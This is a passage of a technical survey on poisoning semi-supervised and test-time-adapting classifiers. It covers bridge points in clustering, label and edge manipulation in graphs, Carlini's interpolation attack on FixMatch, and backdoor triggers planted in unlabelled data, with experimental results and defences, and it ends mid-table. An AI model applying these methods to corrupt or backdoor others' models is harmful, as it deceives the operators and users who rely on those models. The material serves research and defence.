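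In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues explain why, using two normally distributed classes. Suppose each input has a million features, each with mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a standard deviation of about 56. The learner multiplies each labelled example by its class, +1 or −1, and averages the results to get a weight for each feature. It predicts a new input's class from the sign of the weighted sum of its features. With ten labelled examples, the error is only about 16% even though each weight is mostly noise, because over a million features the noise largely cancels out while the signal adds up.

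If an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.25, it moves each one in whichever direction hurts the classifier. The noise in the weights then no longer cancels out, and the error rises above 99%. Estimating the weights more precisely reduces this error. The first classifier is still right about 84% of the time on unaltered inputs, so it can label 1,000 unlabelled examples for a new estimate. Its mistakes shrink the average signal to 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 of its true size, but averaging over 1,000 examples reduces the noise tenfold. The error under attack falls to about 0.2%. Carmon and colleagues compare the procedure to two steps of EM.

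Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that a single label suffices in a less noisy version of the same model, given enough unlabelled examples.

Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images and used it to label 500,000 more from the web. They then trained a second network on all of them, penalising it when a small change to an image altered the network's output. When an adversary could change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 levels out of 255, the second network was 62.5% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the same kind of training without the extra images. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Without the penalty, self-training on the same images gave 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% under attack, so the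 extra images protected the network only when combined with the penalty.

Uesato and colleagues started with 4,000 labelled images. Under a somewhat weaker attack, their classifier's accuracy was 32.5% when trained on those images alone and 54.1% when trained with 32,000 unlabelled images as well. Giving the unlabelled images their true labels raised accuracy only to 55.5%.

Carmon and colleagues also considered unlabelled sets in which only a share α of the examples is relevant and the rest are noise. Self-training still works, but it needs 1/α times as many relevant examples as it would without the noise. If a tenth are relevant, it needs ten times as many relevant examples, and therefore a hundred times as many unlabelled examples in total. The calculation assumes that the irrelevant examples are random, and an adversary would choose them more carefully.

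## First attacks on clusters, graphs and mixtures, 2013 to 2020

A few unlabelled examples can do more damage than many random ones if an adversary places them where the learner gets its information about the classes. Researchers first studied this systematically for clustering algorithms, which group inputs without using labels.

### Bridges between clusters

Single-linkage clustering starts with every input as its own cluster. It repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, measuring the distance between their nearest members, and stops when the closest pair is further apart than a chosen cutoff. Suppose two clusters of a thousand points each are 1 apart and the cutoff is 0.6. A single new point halfway between their nearest members is 0.5 from each cluster, so all 2,001 points end up in one cluster.

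Dutrisac and Skillicorn described such bridges in 2008, and *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) presents a general attack based on them. The adversary knows the data, the features and the algorithm, and can add inputs but not change existing ones. The algorithm separates k clusters by cutting k − 1 links, and the midpoint of each cut link is a candidate bridge. The adversary adds the bridge expected to change the grouping most, then repeats the search.

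The main practical test used malware. Security analysts group malicious programs by behaviour so that they can write detection rules for whole families. They often collect the programs from the open internet, so a malware author can contribute samples. Biggio and colleagues grouped 475 programs by six features of their web traffic, which produced about nine clusters. Adding 25 bridge points, 5% of the resulting data set, raised the number of clusters to between 20 and 25.

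The bridges therefore split clusters more than they merged them, probably because the algorithm in this test readjusted its cutoff after each addition to stay as close as possible to the original grouping. A lower cutoff undoes a bridge, but it also breaks up loose clusters. No real user could choose the cutoff this way, since it requires knowing the grouping before the attack. In a second test, with 990 images of the digits 0, 1 and 6, adding two images raised the number of clusters from three to 100, the maximum allowed. Randomly placed points had no such effect on the malware or the digits, because each one formed its own cluster.

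Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups programs by the system calls they make. To keep each poisoned sample malicious, the adversary started from real malware and only added behaviour. This time the researchers set the cutoff beforehand on separate data, and the clusters merged. On malware collected up to 2009, a poisoning rate of 2% reduced 40 clusters to five, and 5% left a single cluster. Because all the data are unlabelled, these rates are also shares of the whole set. On samples from 2013, the attack stopped working before it had merged all the clusters. The best bridges were too far from the clusters they were meant to join, perhaps because these samples had fewer distinct features for the adversary to add.

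Bridges also work against classifiers that place their boundary in a sparse region. In the earlier example of a transductive support vector machine, the boundary lay at 7.5, in the wide gap between the points at 6 and 9. If an adversary adds unlabelled points at 7 and 8, every gap is 1 wide and the unlabelled data no longer make one boundary better than another. Carlini later adapted bridges to steer image classifiers.

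*Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) proves that k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster average, is vulnerable to poisoning. By altering one point, an adversary can move other, unaltered points into the wrong cluster. Biggio and colleagues had expected algorithms based on averages to resist poisoning better than single linkage, because single linkage depends only on the nearest points. Later attacks target clustering by neural networks. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), a trigger disrupted the clusters produced by poisoned networks, which still grouped clean inputs with 88% to 89% accuracy.

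### False labels in a graph

Label propagation gives each unlabelled node the average score of its neighbours. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, made the first systematic study of poisoning such methods. Their main attack changes labels and leaves the inputs alone. If the two classes have labels +1 and −1, the score of unlabelled node i is

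f_i = Σ over labelled j of K_ij y_j

The weights K_ij depend only on the graph, so flipping label j changes node i's score by 2K_ij. The weights for each node add up to 1, so a label with more than half the weight determines that node's class whatever the other labels are.

An isolated labelled example can strongly influence the predictions for a whole region of unlabelled ones. On images of the digits 1 and 7, Liu and colleagues lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 50% by flipping three labels, although their abstract gives the number as two out of 50. With 1,000 labels, the attack took five flips on the digits and about 30 on news articles. Extra labels help because the prediction for each unlabelled example then depends on several labelled ones, most of which are still correct.

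The adversary in these tests knew the inputs, the true classes of the unlabelled examples and the settings of the algorithm. Hiding the true classes offered almost no protection, because an adversary that used the algorithm's own predictions instead chose the same labels to flip in all but one case. Liu and colleagues also describe an attack that alters the labelled inputs instead of their labels, which changes how strongly those inputs are tied to their neighbours.

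Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, also changed only labels, but assumed that the adversary knows less. Their adversary sees the inputs and the known labels, but not the true classes of the unlabelled examples or the algorithm in use. For each labelled example, the adversary counts the unlabelled examples that receive more than half of their direct label influence from it, then flips the labels with the highest counts. This method is quick to compute but approximate, because it ignores influence that passes through intermediate nodes.

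In their main test, a quarter of the examples had labels, and the adversary flipped up to a fifth of these, or 5% of all data. This raised the error rates of classifiers trained on the resulting labels by 16 to 45 percentage points. On average, the attack raised the error by 50% more than Liu and colleagues' methods did, though the difference was not statistically significant on news articles.

The same counts can guide a defence. Having a person check the most influential labels cut the average error by more than half, whereas spending that effort on labelling new examples cut it by less than 15%. Carlini considers poisoning labels easier than poisoning unlabelled data, because the adversary controls the labelling process.

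### False connections in a graph

An adversary without access to the labels may still control some of the connections. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, considered someone who runs fraudulent accounts on a social network and adds or removes connections to make the accounts pass as normal.

The detector Wang and Gong attacked gives known fraudulent accounts a positive starting score, known normal accounts a negative one, and all others zero. An account's final score is its starting score plus a small fixed fraction of the sum of its neighbours' final scores. The detector classifies accounts with a negative final score as normal. To find the useful changes that took the least effort, Wang and Gong let each possible change take a value between 0 and 1, adjusted these values step by step to lower the fraudulent accounts' scores,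 and rounded them to 0 or 1.

They chose 100 fraudulent accounts, all of which the detector had caught, and allowed up to 20 changed connections for each. The largest test used a Twitter graph with 21 million users and 265 million connections, in which the fraudulent accounts were ones that Twitter had suspended. In the other three graphs, they made the fraudulent nodes by copying real ones. These are the shares of the chosen accounts that the detector missed when the accounts were picked at random and every change cost the same:

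| Graph | Average connections | Random changes | Simple rule | Optimised changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 44 | 4% | 39% | 78% |
| Enron email | 11 | 6% | 67% | 100% |
| Epinions reviews | 21 | 3% | 73% | 98% |
| Twitter | 25 | 2% | 40% | 85% |

The simple rule first cuts an account's ties to other fraudulent accounts, then uses any remaining changes to connect it to random normal ones.

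Equal costs favour the adversary, because connecting to a normal account requires its user to accept the connection or lose control of the account. Wang and Gong therefore also tried a cost of 1 for a connection between two fraudulent accounts, 10 for one to a hijacked normal account and 100 for one to any other normal account. The detector still missed 82% of the chosen accounts on Twitter and 60% on Facebook. The attack also remained effective when the adversary knew only a fifth of the graph.

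### Outvoting a label with unlabelled nodes

An adversary who can only add unlabelled inputs can achieve something similar against label propagation. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published experiment. Suppose a target's only neighbour is an example labelled 0, so its score is 0. The adversary adds k unlabelled nodes, each tied to the target and to an example labelled 1. If t is the target's score and n is the score of each added node, averaging gives

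n = (1 + t)/2

t = (0 + k n)/(k + 1)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

t = k/(k + 2)

One added node raises the score to 0.33, two raise it to 0.5, which is a tie, and three raise it to 0.6, which flips the class. Each added node counts for half as much as the true label because its influence passes through two edges.

If the target has ties to d examples labelled 0, the score becomes k/(k + 2d), so the adversary needs more than 2d nodes. For a target with ten such ties, the adversary needs at least 21. Wang and Gong's detector uses a different rule, but they also found well-connected accounts harder to disguise. They attribute the lower success on Facebook to its high average number of connections.

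In a social network, the adversary would have to persuade the labelled users to accept the new links. Many learners instead build the graph by connecting similar inputs, so the adversary only has to submit inputs that resemble both the target and an example of the other class.

### Pulling a mixture component away

A mixture model can also fail because the mean of each component is a weighted average of the data. In the earlier example, with a labelled A at 0, a labelled B at 3, and unlabelled points at 1, 4 and 5, EM put the boundary at 2.24. In this second illustration, an adversary adds ten unlabelled points at 8 to those five.

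In the first E-step, all ten go to class B, which is the nearer of the two. B's mean becomes

m_B = (3 + 0.18 + 4.00 + 5.00 + 80) / (1 + 0.18 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 10) = 92.18 / 13.18 = 6.99

A's mean is 0.45, as it was without the attack, so the boundary moves to 3.72. This is already beyond the labelled B at 3, and further rounds make matters worse:

| Round | m_A | m_B | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
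| Start | 0 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 6.99 | 3.72 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 7.11 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 7.17 | 4.11 |
| 5 | 1.57 | 7.30 | 4.44 |
| Limit | 1.69 | 7.33 | 4.51 |

As B's mean moves away, EM reassigns the point at 4 to class A, which raises A's mean. EM is working correctly throughout, and the likelihood rises in every round. The error arises because the data now form three groups and the model has only two components.

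The adversary needs fewer than ten points. Two points at 8 move the boundary to 3.06, just past the labelled B. One point at 20 moves it to 7, which puts all five original points in class A.

Giving the unlabelled data a lower weight, as Nigam and colleagues did, limits the damage. With a weight of 0.1, the ten points at 8 move the boundary from 1.66 to 2.75, so the labelled B stays on the correct side. But 16 points would push the boundary past the labelled B, so the lower weight only increases the number of points the attacker needs.

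Statisticians had studied the same weakness without an adversary in mind. *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures* (Hennig, 2004) fitted two normal components to 50 unlabelled points, 25 around 0 and 25 around 5. Adding one point at about 15.2 made one component fit only that point, leaving the other to cover all 50 original points. Component distributions that allow for more extreme values tolerated a much more distant point, up to about 3.8 million in one case, but each could still fail if the point was far enough away.

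Letting the data determine the number of components is a much better defence against distant points, because each point can have its own component. Hennig calculated that it would then take more than 650,000 distant points to merge the two original groups. But an adversary could still merge them by adding points between them, since 13 points spaced evenly from 1.8 to 3.2 were enough to make a single component the preferred fit.

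### What the labels would reveal

Each attack makes a different assumption false, and genuine labels can sometimes expose it.

| Assumption | How an adversary exploits it | What correct labels may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the right form | Adds a group that the model can fit only by moving a component | Labelled examples that the fitted model puts in the wrong class |
| Dense groups share a class | Fills the gap between two groups | Both classes within one group |
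| Neighbours share a class | Adds neighbours or connections around a target | Errors on nearby labelled nodes when the learner hides their labels |
| Both sets have the same source | Adds inputs from elsewhere | Regions with many unlabelled examples and no labelled ones |

In the mixture example, the final model gives the labelled B at 3 a probability of only about 0.02% of belonging to class B. Comparing the model's predictions with the labels would reveal this clear warning sign, but only because a labelled example happens to lie in the region that changed class. If the only labelled B had been at 5, the poisoned model would have classified both labelled examples correctly.

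A bridge between two whole groups is also fairly easy to detect, because the merged group usually contains labels of both classes. If the groups are equally large and each holds one class, five randomly chosen labelled points all fall in the same group only about 6% of the time.

An attack on a single node in a graph is harder to detect. Label propagation fixes the labelled nodes at their given values, so its output on those nodes always matches their labels. The learner can hide some labels and predict them from the rest, but those predictions may not change if the adversary has altered only the target's surroundings. If the adversary has flipped labels, the labels are no longer reliable evidence, and someone has to recheck them.

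A learner can compare where the labelled and unlabelled examples lie without fitting a model. In the mixture example, ten of the 13 unlabelled points are at 8, and two labelled examples drawn from the same source would both miss that spot only about 5% of the time. Detecting smaller attacks this way takes far more labels. If poisoned examples make up 1% of the unlabelled set and occupy a region of their own, the learner needs about 300 labelled examples before finding none there is equally suspicious. At 0.1%, it needs about 3,000, even if it already knows which region to check.

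## Steering chosen predictions with unlabelled data, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Carlini showed that an adversary who poisons 0.1% of the unlabelled set can often make a neural network assign a chosen image to a chosen class. A learner with few labels is unlikely to detect so few poisoned examples. The attack only adds unlabelled images, whereas most earlier attacks on semi-supervised classifiers changed labels or the connections of a graph.

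### What the adversary controls

An adversary might want a classifier to label a particular photograph of a dog as a bird. The victim trains the classifier on a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones from the internet, where the adversary can post. Carlini assumes the adversary can add images amounting to less than 1% of the unlabelled set, but cannot label them or alter the labelled set.

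The adversary knows the type of network and the training method, and has a copy of at least one picture the victim has labelled "bird". The adversary might get such a picture from a data leak, or by recovering training examples from a trained model.

### A path of blended images

Posting the dog photograph by itself would achieve nothing, because the network would give it the same pseudo-label as the clean dog pictures around it. The adversary therefore also posts a series of blends between the labelled bird x′ and the target x*:

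x_α = (1 − α) x′ + α x*

At α = 0.25, for example, each pixel is three-quarters bird and one-quarter dog. On CIFAR-10, with about 50,000 unlabelled images, a poisoning rate of 0.1% allows 50 images in the series. With FixMatch, which trains only on pseudo-labels that reach 95% confidence, the label spreads as follows:

1. The network learns from the labelled example that x′ is a bird.
2. It gives nearly identical images the same class, partly because it trains on altered copies. The first blend soon passes the threshold.
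3. The network trains on this blend as a bird, which raises its confidence that the next one is a bird too.
4. The process repeats along the series until the dog photograph has the pseudo-label "bird".

In label propagation, a label's influence fades with each step along a chain, but in this attack it doesn't, because FixMatch treats every prediction above the threshold as certain before training on it. The blended images form a thin line through the sparse region between birds and dogs, which violates the cluster assumption. They resemble the bridge points that merge clusters, but the attacker uses them to change the predicted class of a single image.

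Carlini checked this explanation by saving the network's predictions after every epoch, or round of training, in one FixMatch run. At first, the network gave each of the ten classes a 10% probability for every poisoned image. After ten epochs it classified the labelled starting image correctly. It then assigned the same label to the other images in the series, in order, and reached the target at about epoch 80.

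The attack's success depends on how the blends are spaced. Of eleven patterns, the best placed them three times as densely near the starting image as near the target, and it succeeded in seven of eight trials at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Even spacing succeeded in four. A pattern with very few blends near the target failed every time, with the label usually stopping about 90% of the way there. When the blends were sparse near the start, the label usually stopped there, but if it got a quarter of the way, it always reached the target. Dividing the same number of blends among several paths was less effective than using one path.

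### How often it worked

The main tests covered three collections of images. For CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, the learner had 40 labels. STL-10 is more realistic, with 1,000 labelled images and 100,000 unlabelled ones from a slightly different source. The table gives the number of successes in eight trials when the adversary supplied 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% of the unlabelled set:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
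|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5, 6, 8 | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 6, 7 |
| UDA | 5, 7, 8 | 5, 5, 6 | not tested |
| FixMatch | 7, 8, 8 | 7, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 8 |

Overall, the attack succeeded in 67% of trials at the lowest rate, 81% at the middle one and 91% at the highest. Clean accuracy did not fall.

Each setting had only eight trials, because one FixMatch run took 20 hours on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and over five days for STL-10. Seven successes out of eight are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 47% to over 99%. Carlini reports two separate experiments using MixMatch on house numbers with 40 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The attack succeeded four times in one and six times in the other. The overall percentages are more reliable than the result for any single setting, although the trials reused the same pairs of images.

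In a larger experiment, Carlini paired 40 starting images with 40 targets and trained a FixMatch model for each of the 1,600 pairs. To save time, he halved the unlabelled set and cut the training to a quarter of its usual length. The success rate was 51% overall, but about 85% when the desired class was "bird" or "cat" and 25% when it was "horse". Some starting images worked with almost any target and others with hardly any. He found no explanation, so an adversary would have to train models to learn which starting images work.

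The attack also works, though less well, when the adversary knows nothing about the labelled set and starts from some other picture of a bird. In a first version, the starting picture and the target always ended up in the same class, but it was rarely "bird" and most often neither "bird" nor "dog". A blend about midway between the two pictures had passed the confidence threshold by chance, and its class had spread in both directions. Connecting the starting picture to several more bird pictures made both more likely to be classified as "bird". Across three methods and two collections, this second version succeeded in 35% of trials at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and in half of them at 1%. The target was misclassified in every trial, but often not as a bird.

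Pixel blends look odd to people, so Carlini also used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and blended the lists instead of the pixels. This attack succeeded in nine of ten trials at a poisoning rate of 1%.

If the victim starts from a pretrained network that the adversary also has, the path can be much shorter. The adversary looks for the smallest change to the dog photograph that makes this network classify it as a bird, and starts the series from the altered photograph. At a rate of 0.1%, this worked in eight of ten trials, and the target changed class very quickly.

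### Are more accurate methods easier to poison?

On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. Four older methods, including Mean Teacher and the Π-model, reached only about 60% accuracy, and the attack rarely succeeded against them. Carlini couldn't improve the older methods' accuracy, so he reduced that of the newer ones by training slightly smaller networks for fewer steps. Across all these models, the attack succeeded more often against the more accurate ones. He concludes that better training methods will probably make the problem worse, because they extract more from the unlabelled images.

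He acknowledges that he may have unintentionally designed the attack to suit the recent methods, since he had worked mainly with those, though he thinks its simplicity makes this unlikely. The weakened models were also trained for less time, so they don't show whether accuracy or training time made the difference. A label that needs 80 epochs to reach its target is less likely to get there when training ends early, whatever the network's accuracy.

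Extra labels also raise accuracy, but they do not make the attack easier. These are the successes in eight trials at a poisoning rate of 0.1%:

| Method | CIFAR-10: 40, 250, 4,000 labels | House numbers: 40, 250, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5, 4, 1 | 6, 4, 5 |
| UDA | 5, 5, 2 | 5, 4, 4 |
| FixMatch | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 6, 7 |

Using more labels, which leaves the network fewer to guess, made MixMatch and UDA less vulnerable to attack on CIFAR-10, but made no clear difference to FixMatch, even with a hundred times as many labels. Vulnerability probably depends on how strongly a method relies on its pseudo-labels. Relying on them more also makes a method more accurate on clean data, so more accurate methods tend to be more vulnerable.

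### Looking for the path

Existing defences are poorly suited to this attack. One retrains a suspect model on clean data, but a semi-supervised learner rarely has a large clean set. Another limits how much any single example can affect training, which protects only against a few poisoned images. Carlini proposes two defences that each pick out a small number of images to remove or show to a person.

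One defence is to look for images that lie unusually close together. Pixel blends are easy to find because any three of them lie on a straight line, and a random search found them in under ten minutes. A more general version clusters the images by distance and removes the largest cluster. This stopped the attacks in tests, but it depends on how the defender measures distance. If the adversary shifts each image slightly or changes its colours, the images may no longer be close in pixel values, although the network still treats them as similar.

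The other defence compares how predictions change during training. Let d_i(k) be the change in the network's prediction for image i between epoch k and the next. If image i influences image j, then j should make a similar change one epoch later, so the defender computes

score(i, j) = Σ over k of ‖d_i(k) − d_j(k + 1)‖²

A low score suggests a strong influence. Suppose the probability of "bird" goes from 10% to 50%, 90% and 90% for one blend, and from 10% to 10%, 50% and 90% for the next. The second blend repeats the first's changes one epoch later, so the score, counting only this class, is 0. If the probability for a clean image goes from 10% to 30%, 40% and 90%, its score against the first blend is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10.

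For each image, the defender averages the five lowest scores. In a typical FixMatch run on CIFAR-10, clean images averaged about 0.02, while every poisoned image was below 0.0002. The pseudo-label of a clean image depends on many neighbours, whereas those of the blended images depend almost entirely on one another. The method separated poisoned from clean images perfectly in every task Carlini tried. When an attack had failed to change its target, the method still found all the poisoned images, but it also flagged up to 0.1% of the clean ones, or about 50 in 50,000. Removing these made no significant difference to accuracy. The clean images closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, so little is lost by removing them.

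The method doubles the training time, since the learner trains once to find the poisoned images and again without them. It would probably miss poisoned images whose predictions depend on many clean ones. Carlini tested it only on his own attack and expects future attacks to defeat it.

Checking the network's confidence is not an adequate defence, because the attack works by making the network confident in its pseudo-labels for the blended examples. *C-Score* (2026) also warns that, even without an adversary, confidence can stop indicating the quality of a pseudo-label when the unlabelled data come from a different source than the labelled data.

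Other attacks need no path. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) describes two that alter training images by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. One lowered FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 30.0%, and the other lowered it to 18.7%. Both attacks reduce overall accuracy rather than steering chosen predictions, so ordinary testing would reveal them.

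### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes one that divides the training set into parts by a fixed rule, trains one classifier on each part, and outputs the class with the most votes. Each poisoned example falls into only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 600 of 1,000 classifiers vote "dog" and 300 vote "bird", each changed vote reduces the lead of 300 by at most two, so an attacker would need at least 150 poisoned examples to change the result.

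The drawback is that each classifier is trained on little data. With CIFAR-10 split into 250 parts, accuracy was 56%, and half of the test images had correct predictions that were guaranteed not to change if five examples were added or removed. In Carlini's main tests on CIFAR-10, even the lowest poisoning rate meant adding about 50 images.

A semi-supervised version divides only the labels among the classifiers and gives each one the whole unlabelled set. With the labels split into 1,200 parts, it classified handwritten digits with 95.6% accuracy, and half of its predictions were guaranteed to withstand 485 changed labels. The guarantee doesn't cover Carlini's attack, because a single poisoned unlabelled image reaches all 1,200 classifiers.

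With voting, learning efficiently need not make a classifier more vulnerable to poisoning. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a learner needs n clean examples to classify an input reliably, voting over a set of N examples can tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned ones. A learner that needs half as many examples can therefore tolerate about twice as many poisoned ones. This doesn't contradict the link Carlini found between accuracy and vulnerability, because the result is about labelled data that a defender has divided into parts, while each of his networks learns from the whole unlabelled set.

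Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, certify predictions on graph data against poisoned unlabelled examples. Their adversary can change the features of some unlabelled nodes by a limited amount. Because training a very wide network is equivalent to fitting a support vector machine, their proof can bound the effect of all allowed changes at once.

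One test used research papers linked by citations. Twenty were labelled and 1,215 were unlabelled, and an adversary might control a tenth of the unlabelled ones. For small changes, almost all the graph networks had a higher certified accuracy than a network that ignored the links and never used the unlabelled papers. Unlabelled data were therefore worth using even in the worst case the proof covers. However, the proof doesn't cover adding new nodes, and Carlini's adversary adds examples.

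*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses self-training as part of the defence. Splitting a graph for voting can leave each part with too few labels. Splitting one graph with seven classes into 281 parts would leave an average of only four labels in each, and splitting it into just 80 reduced accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. The method adds pseudo-labels and predicted connections to each part. It computes a part's pseudo-labels from that part's labels alone, so a false label still affects only one vote. The guarantee covers false labels and connections, but assumes that the nodes' features are clean.

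### Models that adapt to each batch

Miller and Uyar trained their classifier on each batch of inputs before classifying it. Test-time adaptation does something similar with neural networks, usually to cope with inputs that differ from the training data, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Anyone who submits an image can therefore affect the predictions for other people's images in the same batch.

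An adversary can change the predictions for other people's images through batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Both values normally come from the training data, but many adaptation methods recalculate them from the current batch. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over 190 ordinary images, and an adversary adds ten images in which it equals 10. The mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 2.39. For an ordinary image with a value of 0.4, the normalised feature changes from 0.4 to −0.04, even though the image itself is unchanged. Many methods also train on the batch by entropy minimisation or with pseudo-labels, which gives the adversary a second way to influence predictions.

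Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, used the first route to push one chosen image in a batch of 200 into a chosen wrong class. Their adversary knows the network's current parameters and can see the other images in the batch. They tested six adaptation methods on artificially corrupted versions of three standard collections. The attack success rates, as ranges over the six methods, were:

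| Malicious images in the batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | | | 58–81% |
| 10 | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
| 20 | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 40 | 83–93% | 99.9–100% | |

The same approach can lower accuracy across a whole batch. Adding 20 malicious images to a batch of ImageNet pictures raised three methods' error rates on the other images from 43–48% to 70–79%. A stealthier version of the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded over 75% of the time with 40 malicious images, and it lowered accuracy on the other images by only about two percentage points.

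Wu and colleagues defended against the attack by mixing the batch's statistics with those from training. If the training values get a weight of 0.6 in the example above, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 1.70, so the ordinary image's feature stays positive, at 0.12. On ImageNet, combining this defence with a network trained to resist small changes to its inputs cut the attack's success rate to about 20% with 20 malicious images. An adversary who can add more images may still succeed.

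Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, consider this adversary too powerful, because users of an online service can't normally see its current parameters or one another's images. Their adversary has only the original network and the answers to its own queries, from which it trains an imitation of the adapted one. One of their attacks uses images that make the network spread its prediction over all the wrong classes, and another uses images that it confidently misclassifies. The table shows the error on other users' images from the corrupted CIFAR-10 collection:

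| Attack | TENT | EATA | SAR | CoTTA | ROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 18.0% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Wu and colleagues, under the new limits | 26.0% | 18.9% | 19.5% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Spread over wrong classes | 73.9% | 29.7% | 24.6% | 17.5% | 17.0% |
| Confidently wrong | 54.1% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 18.1% | 19.1% |

TENT trains on every image by minimising entropy. EATA skips images with uncertain predictions, which helps against the first of the new attacks but much less against the second. CoTTA and ROID limit the damage by averaging the network's parameters over many updates, as Mean Teacher does. The error without any adaptation is 43.8%, so an operator under attack would do better to switch TENT off but keep CoTTA running.

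*R.I.P* (2024) shows that an attacker can make a continually adapting model collapse without access to its parameters or to other users' images. An adapting model can also reinforce its own errors without an attacker. Some language models adapt by answering a question many times and rewarding the most common answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when that answer is wrong, each round of training makes it more common. This happens more often on harder questions.

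Many of these attacks push so many images into one class that an operator could notice even without labels. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) avoids this excess by changing predictions only for images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch. Someone could stick the patch on an object that other users photograph. The adversary has the original network but doesn't know the adaptation method or see other users' images.

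The adversary prepares by repeatedly dividing its own images into three groups: images with the trigger, which stand in for victims' images, images that stand in for ordinary users' images, and the malicious images it will submit. It adjusts the malicious images so that the model predicts the chosen class for the first group without changing its predictions for the second. These aims conflict at almost every step. In one set of tests, adding the two aims together gave a success rate of 38%, while giving the attack priority gave 91%. Across five adaptation methods and two triggers, the attack succeeded for 79–96% of triggered images on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 88–97% on corrupted ImageNet. Without the attack, fewer than 4% of triggered images were assigned to the chosen class.

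Filtering out images with low-confidence predictions doesn't help, because the network's confidence is higher on the malicious images than on ordinary ones. *MedBN* (2024) proposes replacing the batch mean with the median, which in the earlier example would move only from 0 to about 0.07. The new attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against this defence. Averaging the parameters, as CoTTA does, cut the success rate to about 13%. But when Nguyen and Nguyen also blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images, the rate rose to 41%, even though they had not tailored the attack to the averaging.

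## Hidden triggers in unlabelled data, 2021 to 2026

Carlini's attack changes the prediction for one photograph, whereas a backdoor works on any picture that carries the trigger. But a backdoor is harder to plant without control of the labels. Suppose the adversary wants the network to classify any picture with a small mark in one corner as "bird", and puts the mark on unlabelled pictures of dogs. The network will normally still give those pictures the pseudo-label "dog", so training on them only teaches it to ignore the mark.

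### A trigger needs a single class

A trigger's effect depends heavily on the pseudo-labels, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there are 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, and 100 carry a trigger. If all 100 get the pseudo-label "bird", the trigger appears in 2% of the images labelled "bird" and in no others. A naive Bayes classifier that adds 1 to each count, as Nigam and colleagues' did, would multiply the odds of "bird" by about 900 whenever the trigger is present. If the classifier gave a picture of a dog a 1% probability of being a bird, adding the trigger would raise that probability to 90%.

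If only 50 of the 100 images get the pseudo-label "bird" and the rest end up in the other nine classes, the multiplier is 9, and the probability that the same picture is a bird rises only to 8%. Neural networks don't count features this way, but experiments suggest that they also tend to ignore a pattern that appears with many classes.

*DeHiB* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attack that tries to force the pseudo-labels the adversary wants. The adversary slightly changes the pixels of pictures from various classes so that a network will mistake them for the adversary's chosen class, then adds the trigger. To find these changes, the adversary trains a network on the victim's labelled examples and computes which changes mislead it. Yan and colleagues reported that the attack worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

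Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 against five semi-supervised methods, poisoning 0.2% of all data. The attack success rate was between 11% and 36% when the adversary had the victim's labelled examples, but about 1% when the adversary had a random labelled set of the same size, and 20 times as much poisoned data did not help. The random distortions used in training undo the pixel changes. The network then recognises a poisoned image of a dog as a dog, and the trigger appears with many different classes.

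### Why triggers from supervised learning fail

Shejwalkar and colleagues next tried putting triggers only on pictures that already belonged to the adversary's class. The network should label these correctly without being misled. They compared three triggers on CIFAR-10: four small bright squares, a faint computed pattern called Narcissus that covers the whole image, and a faint regular grid of their own design. These are the attack success rates:

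| Trigger | Supervised | Supervised, with strong distortions | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
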